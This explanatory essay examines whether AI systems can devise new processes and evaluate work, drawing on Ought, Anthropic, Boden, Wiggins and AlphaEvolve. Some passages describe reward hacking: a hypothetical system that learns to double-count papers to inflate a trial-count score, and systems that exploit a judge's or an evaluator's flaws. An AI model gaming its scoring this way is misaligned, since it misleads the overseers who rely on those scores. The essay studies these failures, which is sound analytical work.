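# Whether AI systems could invent new processes and judge their own work

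## What it means to give an AI system a creative responsibility

People who delegate work to an AI system have usually still devised the method and judged the result themselves. Whether AI systems could do both depends on several different abilities, which people often conflate when they discuss AI.

A process is a repeatable way of doing a kind of task, such as a research method, an algorithm or an office workflow. A creative responsibility is an ongoing assignment to devise a process or set the standard that work must meet, rather than to follow a method someone else designed. It requires evaluative judgement, the ability to tell better work from worse, including when no fixed test can decide.

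Most of these systems were developed from language models, which are programs that predict text. In a 2022 essay for the OECD, Byun and Stuhlmüller, then at the American machine-learning lab Ought, gave an example from OpenAI's model GPT-3. After the words "The dog chased the", the model gave "cat" a probability of 12%, "man" 6% and "car" 5%. To train such a model, developers show it a stretch of text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust its parameters (the numbers it has learnt) so that the right continuation becomes more likely. A surprising range of tasks can be treated as text prediction, including summarising, answering questions and writing code.

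An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, for instance by running code or searching the literature. Developers often train such models further by reward. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score can come from an external check, which is a test whose result does not depend on a model's opinion, such as a proof checker, a measurement or a working experiment. Many kinds of work have no such check, so developers may ask an AI model, called a judge, to assess the work. They usually give the judge a criterion (a stated standard) or a rubric (a list of criteria, often with weights). Any scoring method can have flaws, and reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the intended work.

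### A ladder of delegation

Handing over "the work" can mean very different things. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a post of April 2022, contains an example simple enough to show the differences. Someone wants to know whether an iron supplement would help or hurt them, and sets about reviewing the literature as follows:

1. Clarify the question: what kind of iron, what benefits, and how the answer will settle whether to take the supplement.
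2. Search for candidate papers.
3. Ask of each study whether it addresses the question in a similar population, whether it is a randomised controlled trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias falls below an acceptable threshold.
4. Throw out every study that fails any of these tests.
5. Combine the studies that remain into an answer that explains the evidence.
6. If none remain, relax the question and go back to the search.

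The Ought team called this far from a great process, but it is good enough. The table lists how much responsibility a person could give an AI system, from least to most.

| Rung | What the system does with the iron question | What the person still supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow a given procedure | Runs the six steps as written | The question, the steps and the thresholds |
| Choose among procedures | Picks the six-step review over, say, following citations outward from one good paper | The question, a menu of procedures and a standard for the answer |
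| Invent a procedure | Works out its own route from question to answer | The question and a standard for the answer |
| Judge results by a given criterion | Decides whether a finished answer meets the standard, for example that a cited trial supports every claim | The question and the standard |
| Write the criterion | Decides what a good answer has to achieve and how much risk of bias is tolerable | The question |
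| Choose the goal | Decides whether iron is worth asking about at all, or whether the person's tiredness probably has another cause | A general remit, such as "help me feel better" |

The rungs are ordered by how much the person gives up, not by difficulty. A model that is bad at devising reviews might still be good at checking whether a summary matches its source.

Even the lowest level of responsibility, following a procedure that people had devised, was hard for AI systems in 2022. Ought was then building Elicit, a research assistant that split a literature review into about ten subtasks, such as search, summary and classification, and gave each to a language model. Engineers specified how the subtasks depended on one another. Ought's progress report and plan, also titled *Elicit*, described one-sentence summaries of abstracts that sometimes contained claims the abstract did not support,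 although the model was given the whole abstract. Further training reduced the rate of misrepresentation to about 10%, which Ought, in a reply to a reader, called obviously still unacceptable.

The plan for Elicit also reached the third rung. A researcher would ask how caffeine affects longevity, and the system would draft a review process for that question: find the 1,000 most relevant papers, keep those published after 2015, pick out the randomised trials, then drop animal studies and studies with fewer than 100 participants. Before anything ran, the researcher could change the thresholds, choose another body of papers, add steps or reject the draft. Every step is ordinary practice in systematic reviewing, so the system would invent a process only in the modest sense that no person had written that procedure for that question.

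For the fourth rung, Ought planned "verifier models" that would check whether an abstract supported a summary or whether the system had extracted the right dosage. These models would apply a standard that someone else had set. The computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider also expected people to set the standard. In a 1960 passage quoted by Byun and Stuhlmüller, he hoped that people would one day instruct computers as they instruct each other, by giving a motive and a criterion by which the one doing the work can tell when it is done. He was happy to leave the method to the machine.

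In practice the rungs are harder to separate than they appear in the table. The first step of the iron procedure is to ask how the answer will settle the decision, which is part of writing the criterion. The third step refers to a threshold of bias that the person would accept but doesn't specify it. The sixth relaxes the question, which changes the goal. Someone who tells a system to "just follow the steps" therefore hands over small decisions from nearly every rung, unless they settled these points beforehand. Most real procedures probably have similar gaps, and whoever carries out the procedure fills them.

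### Supervising the steps or the result

How people check a system depends on which responsibilities they have handed over to it. The Ought team placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process supervision to outcome supervision. Under process supervision, people break the task into steps they can understand and train or check the system on each one. Under outcome supervision, they look only at the final result and let an optimiser adjust the whole system until the results improve.

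Their example of the second kind was MuZero, an algorithm that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data or hard-coded rules. MuZero has three neural networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training tunes all three together to win, so that network need not represent anything a player would recognise as the state of the board. Their example of the first kind was the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no earlier launches of the same telescope to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

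Ought could have collected many questions with finished literature reviews and trained a network to turn a question into a review. The team expected this to produce reviews that looked legitimate, but they chose instead to study how experts work and build the steps one at a time.

They gave two reasons for process supervision. First, outcomes are often missing for the tasks that matter most, such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions, where nobody can wait thirty years to find out whether the advice was good. Second, when outcomes can be measured, a system under enough pressure to score well will eventually find ways to do so that have nothing to do with what people wanted. Process supervision, if it works, avoids both problems because people trust the result based on the reasoning behind it.

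The Ought team conceded that end-to-end training almost always beats structured systems on any single metric, and that computer vision and language processing both started with structured systems and later abandoned them. A system can also print sensible steps while the computation that produced them stays opaque. Ought's answer was to keep each opaque part small, which suits a model that classifies one abstract at a time much better than an agent that works alone for hours.

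The Ought team's 2022 proposals would have left people only partly in charge of the method. The designer could split a long task into short ones, the team wrote, but for the sake of scale the system could do this itself while it ran, since splitting up a task "is another subtask". In the plan for Elicit, they described a similar ideal for adding new subtasks to the tool. The team would ask for a subtask in one line, such as categorising whether a study is a randomised controlled trial. Some combination of models and contractors would then generate a plan for it, criticise and improve the plan, and carry it out without the team stepping in.

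They also sketched how such a system might stay understandable. One component suggests an action and gives reasons for it. Suppose it suggests altering some of the system's own weights because this improves results on some metric, though it also makes the parts harder to interpret. A second component weighs the benefits against the drawbacks and rejects the suggestion because every component is supposed to have a clear role. Together, the two components cover the third and fourth rungs, devising a change and judging it, but the designers set the standard that the evaluator applies. The team admitted that this thought experiment made the safe region look narrow. It also assumes that the evaluator judges correctly.

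Byun and Stuhlmüller's OECD essay describes the same division of labour in friendlier terms. A researcher would run a "laboratory" of AI assistants. Some would help the researcher think about how to delegate, and pass subtasks on to other assistants. Others would help evaluate the results, or represent the researcher's preferences about which questions to work on. The researcher would ideally stay in "the architect's seat", able to inspect and correct any subtask. Byun and Stuhlmüller also gave a warning that has held up well. Language models might become good enough to speed up the production of papers while remaining poor at weighing arguments and evidence, and academic incentives would then reward people for publishing low-quality work.

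### Where the division of labour stands

The clearest statement from a developer about what work people have handed over to AI is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that in engineering, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In research, Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in choosing goals.

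Anthropic explained this by describing how its own staff gain responsibility. A new employee gets a specified task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. These levels correspond roughly to the first, third and sixth rungs of the ladder, and Anthropic placed Claude at the middle level. In one of its examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimated that this would normally take two to three days.

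The seniority scale does not separately cover deciding whether work is good, and the evidence on that is more mixed. Anthropic said people keep an advantage in judging which problems matter, "which results to trust" and when an approach is a dead end. Its automated researchers designed their own experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Yet Anthropic has delegated some of the judging. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the codebase before they are merged, and a retrospective analysis by Anthropic found that such a review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company also reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, a rise of 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge decided which sessions counted as successes, so one of the main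 figures supporting the claim that people no longer need to supply the method rests on an AI system's assessment of work by models of the same family.

Later evidence mostly points the same way. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported Anthropic's September 2026 figure for the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. In October, Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* covered an Anthropic study of the company's own staff, which found that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. People's attention has become the scarce resource, which explains why a company would want to give AI systems more of the judging but is not evidence that they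 would do it well.

An outside assessment came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. But staff told METR that research advanced mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions. METR saw "some signs" that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic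 co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on METR's word. METR also warned, as Infobae reported, that the index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. Evaluative judgement matters least for these tasks, because a test can show whether the work succeeded.

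Scientists outside the AI companies seem to delegate in a similar pattern. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* reported on an Anthropic study of 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions with Claude, compared with 27.6% of researchers' working time, and writing made up 32%, compared with 16%. Coming up with ideas and hypotheses made up only 4.2% of those sessions and 2.1% of sessions with the coding tool Claude Code, compared with 7.1% of working time. Shares of sessions and shares of time aren't directly comparable, and scientists might keep this work for themselves because they enjoy it. Still, the low share suggests that few of them yet rely on a model to come up with research questions.

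### The argument for handing over both

The following argument is a reconstruction of what would have to be true to go further and give AI systems responsibility for both the method and the judging. None of the people and organisations above puts it in this form, though Ought's suggester and evaluator would need most of it to be true.

1. AI systems can devise processes that are new and good.
2. They can tell good work from bad, their own included.
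3. The standards they apply or write are ones that people would endorse.
4. Their verdicts stay accurate when developers optimise a system to earn them.
5. The errors that remain are rare enough, and recoverable enough, for the work in question.

Therefore people could give AI systems both responsibilities.

Each premise can fail while the others hold, as the iron question shows. A system might write a much better review procedure than Ought's six steps but be unable to tell a careful review from a sloppy one. It would then meet the first premise but not the second. Or it might rank reviews with perfect consistency by whether they show that the supplement raises iron levels in the blood, when the person wanted to feel less tired. The third premise would then fail, because the system would be judging accurately by the wrong standard.

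The fourth premise is easy to confuse with the second. A judge might agree with experts on a thousand reviews whose writers had never heard of it. If developers then use its scores as the reward for training a system that writes reviews, the system may, over many attempts, find features that the judge overrates, such as a confident tone or a long list of references. The judge's accuracy on the new reviews can then fall sharply, even though the judge hasn't changed. A test of how well a model judges existing work is therefore evidence for the second premise but little evidence for the fourth.

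The fifth premise depends on the stakes as much as on the system. A wrong answer about iron costs most people the price of a bottle of tablets, but it could do lasting harm to someone with haemochromatosis, a condition in which the body stores too much iron. An error rate that is fine in the first case may be unacceptable in the second, so a general reliability figure is not enough to judge both.

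Parts of the argument can also be accepted without the rest. In mathematics, a proof checker can supply the judgement that the second premise requires, so a system could take on a good deal of responsibility without judging for itself which proofs are correct. Someone who accepts only the first premise can still let a system devise methods, provided that people judge its work and have the time to do so. Anthropic described a similar arrangement in June 2026 and reported in the same document that human review of code had already become a bottleneck.

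## What counts as inventing a new process

The argument's first premise is that AI systems can devise processes that are new and good. Whether this is true depends largely on what "new" means. The caffeine review in Ought's plan for Elicit was new only in a modest sense, and under a stricter definition it might not be new at all.

Most later writers start from a distinction that the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew in *Creativity in a Nutshell*. She counted an idea as creative if it was new, surprising and valuable, and she separated two meanings of "new". An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it. A P-creative idea is also historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody is known to have had it before. Suppose a student looks for a name in a long alphabetical list by opening it in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the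 name, and repeating. If she worked this out alone, her idea was P-creative but not H-creative, because programmers have long known the method as binary search.

Boden added that a child might deserve less credit for a striking comparison if an adult had been feeding her parts of it. The same doubt applies to language models on a much larger scale, because their training text may contain all or most of the method. Showing that a method was new to the model requires knowing what was in the prompt and the training text, and outsiders can rarely inspect the training text. It is easier to check whether the method is new in history (H-creativity), because the published record can be searched for earlier examples.

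Many users need neither kind, only a method that is new to their own field or office. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins (2006) allowed for this in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, where he defined an artefact as novel if nothing identical to it or like it had existed before in the context where it was produced. People can disagree about what counts as "like" and what counts as the "context", so any measured rate of novelty depends on how the researchers defined both terms.

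Surprise is even vaguer, but patent law offers a usable test. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) notes that most patent laws require an invention to be useful, previously undisclosed and not obvious to someone ordinarily skilled in the field. A caffeine review that keeps papers published after 2014 instead of 2015 may be new, but it would fail this test because the change is obvious.

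### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden described three ways of arriving at a creative idea, one of which is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. For example, reviewers have estimated how many relevant papers their searches missed by borrowing a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. Ecologists mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish appear in a second. If one search finds 60 relevant papers, a second finds 50, and 30 appear in both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two searches found 80 different papers, so about 20 are probably still missing. Boden insisted that a good combination needs an intelligible link between its parts, unlike marbles shaken together in a bag. Here, the link is that a paper found by both searches corresponds to a marked fish that is caught again.

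The second way is to explore a conceptual space, Boden's term for a structured style of thinking that a group already shares. She compared this exploration to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map. The caffeine review is an example, because the accepted style of systematic reviewing already allowed for it.

The third is to transform the space, so that people can think things the old style ruled out. A review was once mainly an expert's written account of other people's studies. Meta-analysis, which the statistician Gene Glass named in 1976, lets a review produce its own result by pooling the numbers from those studies into an estimate that none of them contains.

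*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) held that AI could model all three forms of creativity. Boden thought transformation produced the deepest surprises, but she didn't think it was the hard part for a computer. She described "evolutionary" programs that make random changes to their own rules and breed the next generation from the best results. Some produced startling images, but a person had to choose the best ones, because nobody could state their aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to apply them. Where the criteria were clearer, as in locating leaks in oil pipelines, the program could make the selection itself.

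### Wiggins's framework

Boden defined the rules of a conceptual space rather loosely, and Wiggins set out to make them precise. He started from a universe of all possible ideas, finished and unfinished, including an empty idea. He then separated three sets of rules that people tend to treat as one.

| Part | What it covers | In the iron review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *U*, the universe | Every possible idea | Every possible answer about the supplement, including a guess and a new experiment |
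| *R*, the rules of the space | Which ideas belong to the accepted kind | What reviewers would accept as a literature review |
| *T*, the traversal strategy | How to get from the ideas in hand to further ones | Ought's six steps, or one reviewer's own habits |
| *E*, the evaluation | Which ideas are valuable | The evidence fits the person, has tolerable bias and settles whether to take iron |

*R* selects from *U* a conceptual space, *C*. *T* works on an agenda, an ordered list of ideas in hand, and turns it into a new agenda. It can combine or compare several items, and it can draw on *R* and *E* along the way. Start with the empty idea, apply *T* again and again, and collect everything that appears on the agenda at any stage. The valuable output is whatever *E* accepts from that collection. In a simplified notation:

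*C* = *R*(*U*)

valuable output = *E*(everything *T* reaches from the empty idea)

*T* may fail to reach some of the ideas in *C*, and it may also lead outside *C*.

Inventing a process then means changing *T* or *R*. A reviewer who starts following citations outward from one good paper has changed *T*. They may find trials that the old search missed, but what they write is still a literature review. Meta-analysis changed *R* because it changed what a review could be. Writing a criterion means changing *E*, for example by deciding that a good answer must include whether the person will feel less tired, when the old standard required only iron levels in the blood.

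Wiggins thought of *R* as something a community agrees on and *T* as one creator's technique. He used this distinction to question Boden's ranking. Changing *R* might admit only one extra, unimportant idea, while searching the existing space might turn up something everyone else had missed. So a system that only improved its *T* could still be very useful.

The framework also helps diagnose why a process yields nothing good. If the iron review finds nothing, good trials may still exist that the search terms missed, in which case *T* needs changing. Wiggins called this generative uninspiration. Or perhaps no literature review could give the person what they want, because trials report averages and the person wants to know about themselves. This is conceptual uninspiration, and the remedy is to change *R* or *E*. The person could, for instance, take iron and dummy tablets in random order for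 some weeks, without knowing which was which, and record how tired they felt. If they want certainty, nothing in *U* will satisfy them, and Wiggins left that "hopeless" case to the system's designer. Ought's sixth step relaxes the question whenever no study survives, which in effect loosens *E* without finding out which of these problems has occurred.

### Searching for rules

Wiggins argued that looking for better rules has the same form as looking for better ideas. The rules in *R* and *T* are expressed in some language, and each rule set that the language can express can be treated as a point in a new universe. Given a test of which rule sets are well formed, a strategy for altering them and a way of evaluating the results, an agent can explore rule sets in the same way as ideas. Transforming a space is therefore exploration one level up. For the iron question, the lower level contains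 answers and the upper level contains review procedures. An agent that drafts five review procedures, tries each on a few questions and keeps the best is exploring the upper level.

To keep the best procedures, a system has to evaluate them. Wiggins's minimal condition was that the new rules must add at least one idea that the original *E* values, so a procedure gets its worth from the reviews it leads to. A system that can't tell a good review from a bad one can only search blindly for better procedures, unless a person or an external check does the judging. In the five-premise argument, the premise about inventing processes is therefore less independent of the premise about judging work than it looks.

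Wiggins left to future work the question of how *E* itself changes. Kyle Jennings, another writer on computational creativity, included a system's ability to change its own standards in what he called creative autonomy.

Wiggins also required that a creator who truly transforms a space be "in some sense aware" of the rules it is applying, since otherwise it has no rules to search over. He put accidents that achieve the same result in a separate category, "serendipitous" creativity. Language-model agents can meet part of the awareness condition quite easily, because an agent can write out its procedure and edit the text. But the text may not describe how the model actually reaches its answers, as the Ought team conceded about printed reasoning in general.

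### Objections in principle

In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had planned, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave several replies. He wrote that Lovelace had no evidence of a machine that could originate anything, but that this didn't show such a machine was impossible. He added that, with enough speed and storage, the Analytical Engine itself could have imitated any other digital machine that could originate something.

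Turing answered the complaint that a machine never does anything "really new" by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what they had been taught. Another complaint was that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he hadn't worked out properly what to expect. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once, which would mean there was no merit in working them out.

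Turing's reply that machines often surprised him does little to show that they can invent processes, since a spreadsheet can surprise its owner while following the owner's method exactly. His proposal to build a simple "child" machine and teach it partly by rewards is a stronger argument. Developers now train language models on the same principle, and nobody specifies the particular way of working that results. But Turing also compared his scheme to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, so a person still decided which machines were worth keeping.

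Other critics grant that a machine can make something new and valuable but deny that this is enough to make it creative. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) discusses a well-known example from the philosopher Berys Gaut, in which someone knocks over some paints and they happen to form a beautiful, original picture on a canvas. Gaut concludes that the person was lucky, not creative, because creativity requires intentional agency. He thinks it also requires understanding and skill. Pearson and colleagues place Sean Dorrance Kelly among the philosophers who require imagination.

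Lindsay Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, accepts that AI models can produce new things, and perhaps things that add to knowledge, but denies that they do so as agents. Their products aren't accidents, but that doesn't make the models agents. A houseplant's growth towards the window isn't an accident either, and the plant doesn't intend it. Brainard also holds that a creative work has to reveal what its maker stands for. ChatGPT wrote her a passable sonnet in praise of cheese, but she saw no reason to conclude that it appreciated cheese.

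Brainard then adds her own requirement, curiosity. She imagines two carpenters. One builds a doll's house from a plan, and the other works out the design as she goes, partly to see what she can make. Brainard counts only the second as creative. She argues that a model can learn, but that it doesn't matter to the model whether it does, and that it pursues nothing until someone tells it to.

She restricts these claims to the models available to the public in the summer of 2023, and part of her case is now out of date. One of her reasons was that GPT-4 had no "inner dialogue" with which to revise its work unprompted, but Franceschelli and Musolesi describe agents that generate an answer, evaluate it and try again. This doesn't affect her point about what matters to a model, since a system can run such a loop without anything mattering to it.

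Curiosity can also mean a pattern of behaviour. *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* adds to Wiggins's framework a creator that responds to a surprising artefact by exploring the part of the space it came from. A system built this way would do much of what curiosity leads an investigator to do, whether or not Brainard would call it curious.

Pearson and colleagues answer the demand for agency with a functionalist account, which considers what a system can do and sets aside what it experiences. In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, they propose that creativity is an ability. A creative system is organised in a way that lets it produce new and valuable things more than once, and not at random. The spilled paint fails this test because nobody expects the same accident to produce a second masterpiece. A black box that kept producing masterpieces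 would pass. Announcing an intention beforehand or explaining the work afterwards is good evidence that a maker has this ability, but it is not part of the ability.

They also cite the growing use of the phrase "creative AI" in books and news. This is weak support because, as they acknowledge, some writers may use the phrase to deny that AI is creative. The test of repeated performance doesn't depend on this evidence.

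### Functional and ontological creativity

Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish functionalist from ontological creativity. Functionalist creativity concerns what an observer can find in the product, such as novelty, surprise and value. Ontological creativity concerns the process behind the product, the person who made it and the surroundings that shaped it. In the functionalist sense, they credit current agents with combinational and exploratory creativity, but not transformational creativity. In the ontological sense, they find that agents have no motivation of their own, don't keep learning from experience, and lack intentions and personality.

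Their case against transformation is that a language model picks continuations that are likely given human text. Even a tool that an agent writes for itself comes from the same model, they argue, so it stays within what people have already thought. This seems to me their weakest step. They make an exception for further training that pushes a model away from human patterns, and training by reward can do that because it favours high scores over resemblance to human text. They also say that testing for transformational creativity may be impossible, which would make it as hard to show that agents lack it as that they have it.

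The newest model they discuss is GPT-5.2, which found a general formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in expressions it had simplified. They class this as extrapolation. But even if they are right, the limit they describe applies to *R*. An agent that writes itself a useful new tool has changed its *T*, and for most jobs people only want a better *T*.

### Which objections matter in practice

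Someone who only wants a better way to review the evidence on iron can ignore several of these disputes. The procedure will find the same trials whether or not its inventor was conscious, deserved praise or cared about the answer. Brainard's example of useful "uncurious creation" is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. She accepts that it may greatly speed up the search for drugs, but quotes the science writer Philip Ball, who objected that the program evades the problem of protein folding because it predicts the final structure without showing how the protein gets there. AlphaFold is a working method for a chemist who needs the structure but not for a biologist who wants the mechanism, because each applies a different *E* to it.

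Other objections do matter in practice. Gaut's paint spill matters because a creative responsibility is ongoing, and one lucky success is poor evidence that a system will manage the next task. The lack of continual learning matters for a similar reason. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that an agent can save new tools and look up new information, but the model that processes them stays the same. If a review procedure fails in March, that failure will lead to a better procedure in April only if a person or a record preserves the lesson.

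Understanding matters most for judging. Brainard borrows an example from the philosopher Susan Wolf about El Greco, the painter known for his elongated figures. If an eye defect had made him insensitive to the elongation, his paintings would be just as haunting, but Wolf thinks we should judge him differently because he couldn't see in them what we see. The defect hardly matters if we only want the paintings, but it matters a great deal if we want him to choose which ones to hang, because he would be choosing by features other than the ones we care about. Similarly, a system that doesn't grasp why people care about bias may still devise a good review procedure, but I would be much slower to let it decide which reviews are good.

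Researchers can also partly test this objection by changing the feature people care about, leaving the rest of the work alone, and seeing whether the system's verdict changes. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model cares about cheese.

### Hard cases

**A known technique in a new field.** The first reviewer to estimate the number of missing papers the way ecologists count fish used an old formula in a new context. By Wiggins's definition, the formula was novel there. Wiggins made the universe *U* wide enough to cover other fields because a narrower one would rule out such transfers. A historian might credit the reviewer with the transfer and the ecologists with the technique.

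For a user, it matters more whether the transfer works. The estimate assumes that a paper found in one search is no more likely to be found in the other. Databases tend to index the same prominent journals, so the overlap is often larger than chance would predict, which makes the estimate of missing papers too low. A system that proposed the transfer without accounting for this would have supplied a new *T* that makes searches look more complete than they are.

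Finding a good method by accident is not enough to invent a process, because someone also has to notice that the method is good. Suppose an agent searching for trials of iron mistakenly enters "ferritin", the name of the protein that stores iron in the body. It finds several good trials that the planned search would have missed and writes an excellent review, but nobody looks at the search log. The review is valuable and the route to it was new, but I don't think anyone has invented a process. A process has to be repeatable, and neither the agent nor its user knows what to repeat. If a librarian later reads the log, sees why the search worked and adds the term to the standard procedure, the invention happens then, and much of the credit is hers.

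**A loophole in a scoring rule.** Suppose developers reward a system for the number of randomised trials its reviews cite. Researchers often publish several papers about one trial. Over many attempts, the system learns to count each paper as a separate trial. The method is repeatable, nobody foresaw it, and it scores very well under *E* as the developers wrote it.

Wiggins called it aberration when *T* reaches ideas outside the accepted space. If all of them are valuable according to *E*, he called the aberration perfect and proposed revising *R* to include them. This makes sense for a real breakthrough such as meta-analysis, but here it would make double counting part of the accepted method.

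The mistake is in *E*, which counted papers when the developers cared about evidence. The framework can't reveal this, because it contains only the *E* that somebody wrote down. A loophole and a breakthrough can look the same within the framework, since both break the accepted rules and score well. To tell them apart, someone has to compare the written *E* with what people wanted from it.

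## What AI systems have invented so far

Most of the methods that AI systems have invented so far came from the same kind of loop. A model proposes a program or method, an external check (nearly always supplied by people) scores it, and the best proposals become the starting point for the next round.

### How the loop works

Suppose someone wants a better program for finding trials of iron supplements. They could set up the loop like this:

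1. The person writes a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator. The evaluator might run each program on twenty old reviews, for which librarians have already listed every relevant trial, and report what share of those trials the program finds.
2. The system takes one of the better programs found so far, puts it into a prompt with the description, and has a language model change it.
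3. The evaluator runs the changed program. If the program crashes or breaks a rule, the system discards it.
4. If the program scores well, the system stores it with the other good ones.
5. The system returns to the second step, often thousands of times.

A loop that kept only the best program would soon get stuck making small changes to it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two remedies. One keeps several populations of programs on separate "islands". The other, MAP-Elites, keeps good programs of different types, such as short ones and long ones, even if some score below the best one.

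Nothing in the loop tests whether the score measures the right thing. If the evaluator counts only the relevant trials that a program finds, a program that returns every paper in the database will get a perfect score. The person would then have to add a penalty for irrelevant papers and start again.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind described FunSearch, an early system of this kind, in *Nature* in January 2024. Its best-known result concerned cap sets. These are sets of points on a grid, with three positions along each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512. Because the result was a program and not just a list of points, mathematicians could read how it built the set.

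AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the loop to larger pieces of code. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a method of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) as AlphaEvolve's most striking achievement. The method taught in schools uses 64 multiplications to multiply two 4×4 matrices. A method that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 uses 49, and AlphaEvolve found one for complex numbers that uses 48. Programmers can cut a larger matrix into 4×4 blocks, and cut those blocks again, so the saving grows with the size of the matrix. The work of multiplying two *N* × *N* matrices then grows roughly as *N* to the power 2.792 (the logarithm of 48 to base 4), compared with 2.807 for Strassen's method.

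AlphaEvolve reached the 48 multiplications by evolving programs that search for multiplication schemes, and the evaluator favoured programs that could find good schemes repeatedly. Wiggins called this exploring one level up. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* also reports that AlphaEvolve found provably better constructions on about 20% of the mathematical problems its developers tried. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, lists uses of AlphaEvolve that include scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and improving the code that compilers produce.

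Other groups have since built their own versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach doesn't seem to depend on anything only Google has. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a similar loop to search for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible and no forbidden pattern. Mathematicians want the grid itself, which is an object rather than a process. The encryption project was closer to inventing a process, since it used AlphaEvolve to improve code that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it.

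People still did much of the work. The evaluator is "typically provided by the user", according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Writing one can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions. The person with the iron search did the same when adding a penalty for irrelevant papers, but in the experts' problems the missing penalty was much harder to spot. In Wiggins's terms, AlphaEvolve improved *T*, the way of getting to an answer, while the experts kept rewriting *E*, the standard.

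### Learning rules found by machine

Training by reward also needs a rule for how a model's parameters should change after each experience, which researchers have usually designed by hand. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that found such a rule automatically. The system trained agents in many game environments and adjusted the rule so that agents using it learnt to score higher. It did not use a language model to propose programs.

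*Paper Notes* (2026), a reader's summary of the article, reports that a rule called Disco57 scored 13.86 on a set of Atari games, higher than earlier rules designed by people. The score is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results so that a few extreme games can't dominate it. The rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, games that weren't used to discover it. A second rule, Disco103, was discovered using a more varied set of environments and did better still.

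The results on new games are the best evidence that the machine found a good general method, since a trick that exploits one game's scoring would probably not help in another. Oh and colleagues also found that the rule made agents predict things nobody had told them to predict, such as upcoming large rewards and how varied their future choices would be. The researchers had to study the rule to learn this, because the search produced no explanation of why the rule worked.

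*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that AlphaEvolve also found VAD-CFR, a new learning algorithm for games such as poker, in which players can't see everything. Algorithms in this family play a game repeatedly and shift towards the moves that would have worked better. VAD-CFR changes how much weight it gives earlier rounds depending on how unstable play has been.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

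Scores for games and multiplications are easy to get. In April 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether a similar loop could work on an open research problem. The problem is a small-scale version of supervising future AI systems that may know more than their supervisors. A weak model labels some examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and researchers look for training methods that make the stronger model perform much better than the weak one.

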